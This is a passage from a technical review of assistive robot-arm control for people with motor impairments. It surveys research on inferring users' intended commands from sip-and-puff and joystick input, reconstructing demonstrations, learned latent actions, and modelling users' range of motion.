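| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 52.3 | 49.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The clearest result is that there were thirteen collisions in the four unassisted attempts and none in the four assisted ones. A rule that stops the hand before it hits a known object should achieve this whether or not it infers anything about the user, so the result is good evidence for the safety check but little evidence for the inference. The man was also nearly 30% faster with assistance, while the woman's times hardly changed. Neither person's workload score changed meaningfully. The man reported hardly any workload even without help, so the score may reflect confidence as much as effort.

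Mode switches went up, by 44% on average for the man. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues had not expected this, and offer two explanations. The robot may have been switching modes to correct the user, or it may have guessed the wrong action, which the user then had to undo. The first would require no extra work from the user and might explain the man's faster times, but the second would mean more work. We can't tell from the total how many of the switches the robot made.

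Both participants found the robot obstructive. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues attribute this to cautious safety settings and to the participants' incomplete understanding of what the assistance was doing. They recommend giving users some signal of what the robot is about to do. This matters more with a sip-and-puff than with most interfaces, because if the robot changes mode by itself, the user's next soft breath gives a different command.

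The calibration also had problems. The woman became confused during the test of her memory of the controls, and the resulting model was noisy, but she still completed the task every time. Choosing a breath to match a prompt is evidently a different skill from steering an arm. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues suggest collecting the calibration data while people operate the real robot. *Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation* (2025), a journal article, also presents the system and includes case studies of people with spinal cord injuries.

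### Is a command that leads to a collision always unintended?

The premise works for moving a cup, since nobody wants to ram a shelf, but other tasks consist largely of contact. *Immersive participatory design of assistive robots to support older adults* describes Henry, a man with a motor impairment who uses a head tracker to operate a mobile robot called Stretch. He uses the robot to feed himself and to scratch itches, and it has to touch him to scratch an itch. The safety rule would treat every successful approach as a slip if his face were on the list of known objects, and would not protect him from a real slip if it weren't. Pushing a door, wiping a table and pressing a lift button pose the same problem.

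The safety rule also makes a very strong assumption about what the user meant. Suppose the sensor in the puff example registers a soft puff that would bring the hand into contact with something. If the person's other puffs register correctly, soft puffs register as soft 70% of the time and hard ones register as soft 10% of the time. With even priors, the probability that the user meant to move is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. The safety rule instead sets the prior for that movement to zero, whatever the evidence. Without the rule, the robot would conclude that the puff was probably a slip only if its prior for "move" were below 12.5%. A prior that low is reasonable when the hand is about to hit a shelf, but not when it is approaching an itchy nose.

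A user who doesn't want a collision may still have meant the command that would cause it. People misjudge distances, especially from a wheelchair when the arm blocks their view, so a user might puff softly on purpose because they think there are five centimetres left before the shelf. The robot should still stop the arm, but it shouldn't substitute a different command, because it would then switch mode or back away when the user had made no mistake in the command. Blocking would serve this user better than correcting, which is the opposite of what the ten-person study found for people who had mixed up their commands.

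The rule also misses errors that cause no collision. A soft puff that registers as hard only changes the mode, which doesn't move the hand, so the robot carries out the command. The user discovers the mistake when their next breath sends the arm in the wrong direction, and the software intervenes only if something is in the way. The rule therefore doesn't correct the mistake the original model was designed to catch. The problem is easier with a recording, because Barsoum and colleagues can look at what happened next and discard any stay in a mode that lasted less than about a second.

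A robot could keep the safety check without using it to infer what the user meant. It would slow down or stop before any unexpected contact, regardless of what the user meant, and use the user's own error rates to decide whether the breath was a mistake. For tasks such as feeding and scratching, the user would also need a way to tell the robot that contact is intended.

### Reading the breath over time

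In *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, Loke and Argall try to infer the intended command from the signal alone. They use a recurrent neural network, a kind that processes a signal one moment at a time and carries a summary of what came before. Theirs consists of gated recurrent units. At each step, such a unit updates its summary $h$ by

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\,h_{t-1}+z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

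where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate summary that includes the newest reading, and $z_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old summary to replace. Training determines how $z_t$ depends on the signal, so the network can hold on to something that happened a second ago if it helps to predict the right answer. Loke and Argall chose this design because it can capture patterns in time and copes with small amounts of data, which is important when every example costs a disabled person a breath.

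Timing can distinguish breaths that a threshold would classify the same way. The pressure of any hard puff passes through the soft range as it rises. A deliberate hard puff might rise steeply and stay high, while a puff meant to be soft might rise slowly and only just cross the threshold. Gopinath and colleagues' model receives the label "hard" in both cases, but a network that takes in the pressure sequence might be able to tell them apart.

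The network has no prior over what the user wants next, so it must rely on the pattern of the breath. In the puff example, a robot that started from even odds would give "move" a probability of 25% after a hard reading. A prior of 0.95 raised this to 86%. To reach the same figure without that prior, the network would need a breath pattern 19 times as probable from a soft puff that registered as hard as from a deliberate hard puff. Some slips may be that distinctive. But the robot can't recover the intended command without some knowledge of the task if a soft puff comes out exactly like a hard one, or if the user forgets the controls and produces the wrong command perfectly.

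The network can help with tasks the robot has no information about. It is also independent of the robot, so the same trained model could work with a different arm. Loke and Argall built it into two forms of assistance for a seven-jointed arm and tested them with people who had spinal cord injuries and used a sip-and-puff device. The assistance reduced collisions. Participants also preferred it to the baseline forms of control for ease and intuitiveness, which answers part of the complaint about the earlier system.

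### When the user is wrong about the controls

A user can also send exactly the command they meant and still get a movement they didn't want, because they expected the robot to respond differently. Three kinds of error can look alike from outside, and each calls for a different test:

| What went wrong | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The input came out distorted | A soft puff registers as hard | Ask for a soft puff |
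| The user forgot a command | They sip to get the next mode, which takes a puff | Show a mode change and ask which breath causes it |
| The user mispredicts the movement | They expect the arm to stop at once, and it coasts | Give them a known target and watch how they steer |

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) addresses the case where the user misjudges how the controls move the robot. Suppose each push of a joystick moves the hand 4 cm, but the user expects 2 cm. To reach a cup 2 cm to the right, they push right and overshoot, then push left and end up back where they started. A robot that assumes the user understands the controls would conclude that they want something 4 cm away, and then that they have changed their mind. A robot that knew what they expected could treat the first push as a request to move 2 cm.

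Reddy and colleagues call these expectations the user's internal model of the dynamics, and infer them from tasks in which the goal is known. They assume a Boltzmann user who rates each action $a$ in situation $s$ by

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

$T$ gives the probability of each next situation $s'$, $R$ is the reward for getting there, $V$ is a softened maximum of the value of everything the user could do from then on, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Ordinary methods set $T$ to the real physics and solve for the unknown $R$. Reddy and colleagues instead solve for $T$, with $R$ set to the known goal, to find the beliefs that would make the user's actions nearly the best available.

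Once the robot has an estimate of $T$, it no longer needs information about the goal. When the user sends a command, the robot calculates where they expect it to lead, then takes the action that would actually lead there, or as close as possible.

Many sets of beliefs about the controls can explain the same behaviour. If the robot has watched only one task, it can explain anything the user did by assuming they thought every button led straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They also try restricting the user's beliefs to movements that some real command would produce, so a user might think "left" does what "down" really does. This version is similar to Gopinath and colleagues' distribution for the user's memory of the controls.

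In a simulated grid of 49 squares, the method could recover the commands intended by a user whose buttons did the wrong things. This was much easier when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it varied from place to place. Another simulated user thought that the arrow keys set a point's speed directly, when they actually accelerated it. That user kept swinging past the target, and the software correctly inferred that the user believed there was no momentum.

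Knowing the goal during training was essential. A rival method that learned the user's reward and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and their solution fits the theorem because the known goals supply an assumption that can't be learned from observation.

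Twelve people, nine men and three women with an average age of 24, then played *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The software compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those that best explained how people played without assistance. People had crashed while playing as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the software settled on a slower game than the real one.

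With assistance, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They evidently noticed the difference between what they had pressed and what they had wanted. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

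It is less certain that the software had found the players' beliefs about the game's physics. People who understood the game but could not react fast enough would also have played as though it were slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 changes of action a minute to 84, so some of the benefit may have come from having more time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people may know the real physics but lack the mental capacity to plan with it.

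This method could mistake a user whose motor impairment makes movement slow or effortful for one who thinks the arm is slow. Help based on that conclusion might still suit them, because it would make the arm easier to keep up with. But Reddy and colleagues assume that beliefs stay fixed. A mistaken belief should fade with practice, after which the robot's correction would cause errors, whereas slow reactions may never fade. Repeated tests on known targets could show when the help is out of date, but the steering alone still could not show whether the robot had been compensating for a mistaken belief or for slow reactions.

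## How can a robot learn from demonstrations limited by the interface?

A demonstration can misrepresent what the user wants even if the robot registers every command correctly. Someone using a sip-and-puff device moves the arm along one axis, changes mode and moves it along another, so a simple reach becomes a series of separate straight movements. Behaviour cloning, a common way to learn from demonstrations, trains a neural network to reproduce the movement the person made in each situation. The network therefore learns to move along one axis at a time, although a robot moving by itself could reach, lift and turn at once.

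One remedy is to correct the demonstration after the user gives it. Another is to change what the user's signals do, so that one push of a joystick produces a useful combined movement.

### From a staircase to a diagonal

Barsoum and colleagues use an algorithm to correct the recording. It needs the arm's position, the control mode, and the distance from the hand to the nearest obstacle at each moment. It first cuts the recording wherever the mode changed, and drops modes that the user only passed through on the way to another. It then determines whether to merge each pair of neighbouring pieces.

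Two kinds of constraint stop the algorithm from merging two adjacent pieces of a demonstration. An environment constraint applies if the robot's hand came within a set distance of an obstacle during either piece, because the user may have been steering around it. A task constraint applies if the gripper opened or closed, because the movements before and after a grasp have to stay in order. If neither applies, the algorithm attributes the break between the pieces to an interface constraint and merges them.

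To merge two pieces, the algorithm stretches the shorter one until both last equally long, then combines them into one movement. Suppose a sip-and-puff user moves the hand 40 cm to the left in four seconds and then 30 cm forward in three. The merged movement takes four seconds and follows a diagonal of

$$\sqrt{40^2+30^2}=50\text{ cm}$$

instead of 70 cm. The hand now travels at 12.5 cm a second, which is faster than the user ever drove it. The algorithm goes through the recording again and again until it finds nothing more to merge. In one joystick recording, it combined movement in all six directions of travel and rotation.

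### Which corners count as choices?

As described earlier, the algorithm keeps a corner between two axes if the user had a two-axis joystick, but cuts the same corner if they had a sip-and-puff. It does this without any model of the person, by never merging movements made within one mode. For a joystick user, it therefore keeps only the corners that the user could have cut without changing mode. Forward–back and left–right share a mode on the joystick, but height is in a different mode, together with one of the rotations. If a joystick user lifts a cup straight up and then carries it to the left, the algorithm will merge the two movements, just as it would for a sip-and-puff user.

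Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that the rule fails when a sip-and-puff user wants the corner, for instance to lift a spoonful of soup clear of the bowl before moving it sideways, or to take a cup around a laptop instead of over it. A sip-and-puff user has to turn a corner whether or not they want to, so the corner is not evidence for or against a preference. The algorithm assumes that they would have taken the diagonal.

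It also discards some evidence that the user did provide. A sip-and-puff user can't move up and across together, but they can choose which to do first. Someone who picks the order at random has a 1 in 32 chance of lifting first in five out of five demonstrations, while someone who needs to lift first will do it every time. Five demonstrations that all start with a lift would therefore favour a real preference over chance by 32 to 1. But the user may have lifted first because the up–down mode was closest on the ring, in which case the order isn't evidence of a preference. Starting some demonstrations in a different mode would help distinguish these explanations.

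The two constraints don't cover every case where order matters. If a user carries a full cup across an open table and then tips it over a bowl, the algorithm may merge the two motions, and the cup will empty on the way. Only a nearby obstacle would prevent the merge.

The algorithm can also send the hand into an obstacle, because it uses distances recorded along the user's path and doesn't measure new ones along the diagonal. In the example with the 40 cm and 30 cm movements, a glass could stand on the diagonal and still be 17 cm from both parts of the original path. With a safety distance of 10 cm, the algorithm would merge the movements and send the hand into the glass, which the user may have been avoiding.

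### Six tasks and two arms

Barsoum and colleagues tested the algorithm on six tasks with an xArm7, a seven-jointed arm made by UFACTORY. The tasks were turning a cup upside-down, pouring cereal, stirring with a whisk, cutting tofu, brushing hair, and pushing a highlighter pen into a pipe with a few millimetres to spare. The same person demonstrated each task with a two-axis joystick and with a sip-and-puff, and had up to 20 attempts to succeed five times. With the sip-and-puff, they succeeded only once at pouring and three times at cutting.

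These are the average changes from the original demonstrations:

| | Joystick | Sip-and-puff |
|---|---|---|
| Time, reconstructed | −25.9% | −33.4% |
| Path length, reconstructed | −11.5% | −23.6% |
| Time, smoothed | 0% | 0% |
| Path length, smoothed | −0.5% | −3.1% |

The smoothed versions come from a standard filter that rounds off sharp corners. It hardly helped, because it leaves the movements in sequence.

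The sip-and-puff path for the pen shortened the most, by 50%. If the user never moves backwards, replacing a staircase with a straight line in three dimensions can shorten the path by at most $1-1/\sqrt{3}$, or 42%, so the algorithm probably also removed some back-and-forth movement. Some of that movement may have been fumbling, but some may have been the user lining up the pen with the pipe.

The next step was to train a small neural network on each set of demonstrations and let it control the arm. Networks trained on the original staircases succeeded at every task on the xArm7, but those trained on reconstructed paths failed at three of the six:

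| Task on the xArm7 | Trained on original paths | Trained on reconstructed paths |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a cup over and set it down | Succeeded | A joint reached its limit before the cup was down |
| Pour cereal | Succeeded | A joint reached its limit before the cereal was in the bowl |
| Push a pen into a pipe | Succeeded | Missed the hole (sip-and-puff) or hit the pipe (joystick) |
| Stir, cut tofu, brush hair | Succeeded | Succeeded |

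The outcomes were the same for both interfaces, except that the pen task failed differently with each. The arm can follow a path that the user has demonstrated, but a reconstructed path can take the joints into positions that nobody has tried. Barsoum and colleagues therefore repeated the cup, pen and stirring tasks on a JACO, whose joints can turn many times in either direction. All three tasks succeeded with both interfaces and both kinds of training data.

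This suggests that the joint limits were a problem with the xArm7 more than with reconstruction itself. But the pouring task was not repeated on the JACO, so no network trained on reconstructed paths completed a pour. It is still unclear whether the algorithm can handle a task in which the robot must carry first and tip afterwards.

The pen task also shows that a close match to the data is a poor guide to success. With the sip-and-puff, the network's error in predicting a demonstration left out of training fell from 3.776 to 0.661 after reconstruction. Yet only the network with the larger error got the pen into the pipe.

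The time savings show that the paths became more efficient, but not that they came closer to what the user wanted. The only demonstrator was one of the researchers, who does not depend on either interface. Barsoum and colleagues plan a study with people who do, and expect them to challenge the algorithm more because they may be skilled at driving a wheelchair but new to steering an arm. In that study, the researchers could ask each participant which corners they meant to make.

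### Learned latent actions

The other remedy keeps the simple interface and changes what it controls. In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to translate a few joystick signals into coordinated movements of the whole arm. A latent action represents such a movement as a short list of numbers, one for each joystick axis. If the robot trains on examples of pouring, for instance, one axis might move the cup across the table and the other might tilt it.

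The translation comes from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and restore it. At each moment of a demonstration, the first network, the encoder $\psi$, receives the arm's state $s$ and its movement $a$, which may consist of seven joint speeds. It compresses them into a latent action $z$ of only two numbers. The second network, the decoder $\phi$, has to recover the movement from those two numbers and the state. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error

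$$\|a-\phi(\psi(s,a),\,s)\|^2$$

After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The joystick supplies the two numbers, and the decoder turns them into joint speeds. Because the decoder also receives the arm's state, the same joystick push can move a fork towards the food when the fork is far away and turn it when it is close.

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) combined this with the goal inference used in shared autonomy. Its decoder also receives the robot's belief about the goal. While the robot is unsure, the joystick mainly indicates which food the user wants. As the robot becomes more confident, the joystick increasingly controls how to cut, stab or scoop that food. The robot also adds its own movement towards the goals, weighted by their probabilities.

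This design can trap a user who changes their mind. If the robot is confident that the user wants the tofu, every push may control some way of cutting tofu, and none may move the arm to another plate. Whatever the user does will then fit the tofu, because the robot has removed the other options. In simulations, users who changed their goal late could not switch away from the first one. Jeon and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that rewards a decoder for keeping every goal reachable by some push.

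They then asked ten able-bodied Stanford students to prepare two dishes with a seven-jointed arm and a two-axis joystick. For one dish, the students cut and picked up tofu. For the other, they stabbed a marshmallow, scooped it through icing and dipped it in rice. The researchers had trained the decoder on 20 minutes of demonstrations, which they gave by moving the arm by hand. Each student tried ordinary controls and latent actions, both with and without help towards the goals.

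Help towards the goals kept the fork significantly closer to the right plate with either kind of control (p < 0.001 overall). Once the fork was there, participants using ordinary controls and help left it at the stabbing angle throughout the dessert, even when they had to scoop, but they changed the angle when using latent actions. Combining latent actions with help took significantly less time than any of the other three versions.

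The study was an early test under favourable conditions. Each student practised each version for up to five minutes, whereas someone who uses an assistive arm every day would know the ordinary controls much better. Jeon and colleagues also expected people with disabilities to give noisier input. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), Losey, Jeon and colleagues later tested the combined system with two disabled men, who had two and three years' experience with assistive arms and controlled the robot over the internet. Each took more than five minutes on the dessert task with a version of his usual controls, but less than two with the new system. One said he had not known at first what the joystick directions meant.

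That confusion is a general weakness of latent actions, because the training doesn't determine whether "right" should mean stab or scoop. Losey and colleagues' software can show the user a few movements and have them choose a push for each. It fills in the rest by assuming that a harder push should give a larger movement, that the opposite push should reverse it, and that a push should do much the same thing in nearby positions. When the software used these assumptions, ten volunteers completed tasks faster and spent less time undoing their own movements.

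Later work tries to guarantee such properties. Przystupa, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators*, use a network that produces a table of numbers $H(q)$ for each position $q$ of the joints. The movement is this table multiplied by the joystick input $u$, so doubling the push doubles the speed of every joint. If the user pushes and then pushes back equally hard, the arm goes from $q_1$ to $q_2$ and ends at

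$$q_3=q_1+\big(H(q_1)-H(q_2)\big)\,u$$

Pushing back would return the arm exactly to its starting point if the table stayed the same. Przystupa and colleagues limit how fast the table can change, and prove that pushing back then always brings the arm closer to where it began, which helps anyone who overshoots. The guarantee weakens as the push gets stronger. For a push of size 0.5, pushing back undoes at least half of the movement.

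In a study with 13 people, the method worked better than an autoencoder for picking up a bottle and moving it. In a harder pouring task, it did about as well as ordinary mode switching. This is a modest result for a method meant to replace mode switching, and suggests the advantage of latent actions depends on the task.

### Whose demonstrations?

Latent actions avoid staircase-shaped paths partly because the demonstrations usually come from a researcher or caregiver without a motor impairment, who guides the arm by hand. Many of the intended users could never do this. The disabled person then controls the robot with movements that someone else chose. If the caregiver never showed the robot how to scratch an itch, the user may be unable to make it do so with the joystick.

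*Giving Sense to Inputs* (Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft, 2025) describes a small case of this. A caregiver guides the robot's arm through a task twice to show how widely the movement may vary. The robot then follows the average path on its own, and the user corrects it with a joystick within the range between the two demonstrations. In pilot tests with laundry, people wanted to push hanging clothes further into the machine, but the arm would not go there. The demonstrator had kept clear of the edge for fear of hitting it, which limited how far users could move the arm. The improved system lets users move slightly outside the demonstrated range. Twenty non-disabled people found it easier to use than its predecessor, and three wheelchair users then tried it on the same tasks.

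Losey and colleagues point out that disabled users can supply demonstrations themselves. If a task is new, they can return to ordinary controls, complete the task, and let the robot add the recording to its training data. But a sip-and-puff recording contains movement along only one axis at a time, so the autoencoder would have no examples of combined movement. Barsoum and colleagues' reconstruction could supply those examples, with the risks already described, but neither group has tested the combination.

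Demonstrations given through an interface are sometimes better for training than those given by physically guiding the robot. In *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (Mehta, Parekh and Losey, 2021), seven non-disabled people demonstrated tasks such as pouring and opening a drawer, both by physically guiding the arm and by steering its hand with a joystick. Decoders trained on each set were tested on a real arm with a simulated user who always chose the best input, and those trained on the joystick demonstrations were more accurate. The joystick gave people less freedom in how they moved the arm's joints, so their demonstrations varied less.

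When the researchers added random noise to the joystick demonstrations, the results got worse. This suggests that a user's tremor could also make them worse, but the researchers didn't test fixed physical limits.

Mehta and colleagues' main proposal was to do without demonstrations, because users who need a caregiver to teach the robot keep some of the dependence it was meant to reduce. Their robot practises in a simulated room, where it earns a reward for getting close to objects and changing them in ways it hasn't recently tried. It then trains an autoencoder on its own behaviour. In tests with the simulated user, this method did better than guiding the arm by hand or using noisy joystick demonstrations, but slightly worse than using clean joystick demonstrations.

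Ten non-disabled people then used it to clear and rearrange a table. They finished significantly faster than with ordinary controls, but their ratings showed no clear preference. The practice reward was for changing objects and contained no information about which changes people want, so the robot had learned to push things off the table, which confused people. Demonstrations provide that information. In another test, the robot learned to reach only two of three cups until the researchers gave it some joystick demonstrations to start from. A few demonstrations from the user, with practice to fill the gaps, may therefore work better than either alone.

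Care providers are still the teachers in some of the newest work. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) had them teach a robot assistive tasks over several visits to a home, without live feedback from a robotics expert. This is closer to everyday conditions than a laboratory study, but the person who will use the robot doesn't take part in the teaching.

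### Letting users define the controls

A user can also decide what their signals mean before giving any demonstration. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (*Curating User-Defined Interface Maps For Robot Teleoperation*, 2025) showed people a robot arm making 12 simple movements, such as going up or turning its wrist. For each one, participants said aloud which command they wanted to use, practised it, and then gave it through the interface. The software learned to predict the movement from the signal. It did the same for eight movements of a powered wheelchair.

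Ten people without motor impairments tried four interfaces. The learned maps worked well for a joystick and for motion sensors strapped to the upper body, where several learning algorithms averaged more than 95% accuracy. Every algorithm did poorly with the sip-and-puff and the head array. These interfaces offer so few signals that people may use nearly the same one for different movements. If someone gives the same short puff for "up" and "forward", no algorithm can tell which they want. Control modes avoid this by giving the puff a different meaning in each mode, but they make the robot's path a staircase.

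The spoken descriptions helped clean up the data. If a person said "puff" and the sensor registered a sip, the software could discard the recording or replace it with an artificial puff. For the three people whose sip-and-puff maps for the arm were least accurate, discarding such errors made the predictions of 10 of the 16 algorithms tested more certain without making them less accurate. The gain in accuracy was slight. Nobody in the study steered a robot with the map they had designed, so it isn't known whether a command that seems natural to someone watching an arm still feels natural after they have used it for an hour.

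## Can a robot model the limits of a user's body?

A robot can model what a user's body can do separately from what the user wants. The model might include how far they can reach, how far they can turn their head and how much they can lift. Therapists can measure most of these limits, and good measurements improve the robot's plans. Inferring the limits from the user's movements is riskier because it requires assuming what the user was trying to do. Either kind of model goes out of date as the user's abilities change.

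### Limits as constraints

Such a model has two uses. When the robot interprets a joystick push or a demonstration, the model supplies the choice set. When the robot plans something the user has to complete, such as taking a bite from a fork, the model restricts the plan:

$$\max_{x}\; r(x)\quad\text{subject to } x\in A$$

Here $x$ is the fork's final position, $r(x)$ is how much the user values that position, and $A$ is the set of positions from which they can take the food. Suppose a user likes to eat from as far to the right as possible and can turn their head 30 degrees that way. The robot brings the fork to 30 degrees. If the user's range later grows to 45 degrees, only $A$ has to change, and the robot brings the fork to 45. A robot that had learned a preference for 30 degrees from earlier meals would keep bringing the fork to 30.

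*SPARCS* (Madan, Jenamani and colleagues, 2022) builds a framework for caregiving robots on this separation. Its user functionality model covers body shape, muscle function, joint limits, involuntary movements and mental abilities such as memory, while a separate behavioural model covers intent and preferences. The team collected clinical data on six people with disabilities, including muscle strength and active and passive range of motion. The active range is how far someone can move a joint themselves, and the passive range is how far another person can move it for them. A robot that hands over a cup needs the active range, while one that guides an arm into a sleeve may need the passive range.

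One of the six, whom they call Natalia, has a spinal cord injury at C4–C5 and can partly move her neck. When she eats in front of the television, she wants to turn her head as little as possible. When she eats with friends, she wants the fork to come to a fixed place on her right, so that the robot is less distracting. Madan and colleagues treat this difference as a change in her surroundings, which they model separately, and keep both models of Natalia the same.

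Madan and colleagues used Natalia's neck measurements to compare three ways of choosing where to bring the fork. The first always used one fixed head position within her range. The second started from her current head position and searched the range of someone with full neck mobility. The third made the same search within Natalia's own range. This third method always found a workable path and required the least neck movement. The fixed position also had a high success rate, but she would have had to turn further.

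The comparison took place in software and treated the measured range as correct. It therefore shows how much an accurate model helps one person, but not how much harm an inaccurate model would do. In the demonstration on a real robot arm, someone else took Natalia's role.

A model can also describe each joint with a single number. Lagomarsino and Tassi (2025), in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments*, use a severity $w$ from 0 (full movement) to 1 (complete impairment), which pulls both ends of the healthy range inwards. The upper end becomes

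$$q_{\text{upper}}=q_{\max}-w\,\big(q_{\max}-\max(q_{\text{start}}+\zeta,\;q_{\text{now}})\big)$$

where $q_{\max}$ is the healthy limit, $q_{\text{start}}$ and $q_{\text{now}}$ are the joint's starting and current angles, and $\zeta$ is a small margin. Take an elbow that can normally bend from 0 to 140 degrees and starts at 80, with a margin of 5 degrees and $w=0.5$. The upper limit is 112.5 degrees, and the matching rule for the lower end gives 37.5. If the user then bends the elbow to 125 degrees, the upper limit rises to 132.5, so the robot doesn't go on treating as impossible something the user has just done.

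Using one number for both ends of a joint's range is crude. Many people can bend an elbow fully but can't straighten it, and the formula would also underestimate how far they can bend it.

Someone still has to specify how severe the user's impairment is. Motion capture is accurate but needs a laboratory, so *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) predicts the range of motion from scores that occupational therapists already record. Its training data came from 11 volunteers, who moved with and without resistance bands that imitated three kinds of impairment. For new people, it predicted the range better than a model without the scores, but it could not distinguish between two people with the same condition.

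In simulated caregiving tasks, the software could be set to treat a position as reachable whenever the user could probably reach it, or only when the estimated probability was at least 95%. The cautious setting led to more successful tasks, and the optimistic one let people do more for themselves. Underestimating a user has a different drawback here than in reward learning. The handover works, but the robot does things the user could have done.

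### Handovers for people with less mobility

In *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints*, Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) designed a handover for people who find reaching hard. The robot grips the object so that the part the user needs stays free, keeps at least 5 cm from the user's hand and face, and holds the object where the hand has the least distance to travel. They compared this with two handovers based on earlier research, one at 75 cm from the body with an arbitrary grip and one at 50 cm with a grip suited to the task.

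Because of the pandemic, they ran the study online. Each of 259 people watched a short clip of each handover, rated it, and picked the animation that best matched their own arm mobility. Their overall preferences were:

| Arm mobility | 75 cm | 50 cm | Close to the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.5% | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| High to medium | 23.1% | 65.4% | 11.5% |
| Low to medium | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
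| Low | 3.2% | 16.1% | 80.7% |

The percentages don't quite fit the group sizes that Ardón and colleagues list. They fit groups of 179, 26, 14 and 31, which add up to 250, the number of people recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. The percentages may therefore leave out the nine volunteers from a Scottish health charity. The two lower groups are small with or without those volunteers, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large for nine people to account for.

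This helps in choosing a default. The odds are 5 to 1 that a new user with low mobility would choose the close handover over the one at 50 cm. The robot should change that default after little contrary evidence, since about one person in five in this group chose something else. If the user twice stretches out to meet the robot, and each stretch is three times as likely from someone who prefers 50 cm, the odds become 9 to 5 in favour of 50 cm.

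The correlation doesn't show what these people would choose if they had more help. They picked from three clips, and none showed a robot that supported the forearm or waited while the user reached slowly. Someone may have chosen the close handover because they dislike reaching, or because it was the only one they could manage comfortably.

The ratings give some reason to suspect the second explanation. All four groups rated the close handover most comfortable, yet hardly anyone with high mobility preferred it overall. Ardón and colleagues conclude that these people wanted some freedom and were happy to share the effort. People with low mobility might want the same if reaching were easier for them.

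Ardón and colleagues also trained software to choose handovers for new objects, with an average accuracy of 90.8%. But they had generated 1,398 of its 1,657 examples from the percentages in the table. The accuracy therefore measures how well the software reproduces a group's pattern, and is weak evidence that a handover suits the person receiving it.

Lagomarsino and Tassi warn that always bringing things to the hand may also encourage "learned non-use", in which a person gradually stops using an impaired arm and its condition gets worse. Their robot keeps the handover within the user's range but places it so that the healthier joints do more of the work. They tested it on people with imitated impairments. Whether a user wants exercise during a handover is also a preference, so the reward should include it.

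### Inferring limits from movement

If nobody has measured a user, the robot could try to work out their limits by watching them. Most of the methods described so far look for an unknown reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hold the reward fixed and look for the added constraints that make the observed movements most probable. They use the Boltzmann model and leave the forbidden movements out of the choice set. If $C$ is the set of constraints, a permitted movement $\xi$ has the probability

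$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $R$ is the known reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over the movements that $C$ still permits. A smaller sum makes those movements more probable, so the best constraint is the one that rules out as much as possible of what an unrestricted person would have done, without ruling out anything this person did.

Suppose people without impairments reach for a cup with as little effort as possible, straightening the elbow in 60% of reaches, raising the shoulder in 30% and leaning forward in 10%. One user leans forward every time. If the user can't straighten the elbow, the probability of leaning rises from 10% to 25%, since 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the user can't raise the shoulder, it rises only to 14%. The method therefore picks the elbow limit first, then checks whether to add the shoulder limit.

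A model that forbids everything the person didn't do would always fit best, but it would be useless. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next barely improves the fit. They learned the reward from people crossing an empty space, then tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the same space. The software correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden. For a user's body, the equivalent of the empty-space data would be recordings from before an injury. These rarely exist, and they can't exist for someone born with their condition.

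In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) extend the method to continuous movement and propose using it on people with lower back pain. A clinician would record a patient standing up from a chair, and the software would infer which joint positions the patient avoids. The team has so far tested it only on simulated pendulums, including one that changes length, which is a rough model of a person standing up. After five demonstrations, the software's two highest-ranked constraints closely matched the true one.

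They also use Bayes' rule to estimate whether a limit exists at all. If $p$ is its prior probability and $\Phi$ is the share of movements in which an unrestricted person would have gone past it, then after $N$ movements that all stay within it

$$P(\text{limit})=\frac{p}{p+(1-\Phi)^{N}(1-p)}$$

In the cup example, $\Phi$ is 0.6 for the elbow. With a prior of 10%, the probability of an elbow limit is 22% after one reach without the elbow movement, 63% after three and 92% after five. If unrestricted people made a movement in only 10% of reaches, five reaches without it would raise the probability of a limit to only 16%.

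This inference depends on the assumed reward. Suppose the user can straighten the elbow but leans forward to keep a loose sleeve out of the soup. They might then straighten it in only 5% of reaches, so five reaches without straightening it should raise the probability of a limit from 10% to just 13%. Software built to assume that they only want to save effort would still put the probability at 92%, because with the reward fixed, it can attribute a missing movement only to a limit or to chance. Here the robot mistakes a preference for an inability, the reverse of the error in the coffee example. As shown earlier, behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

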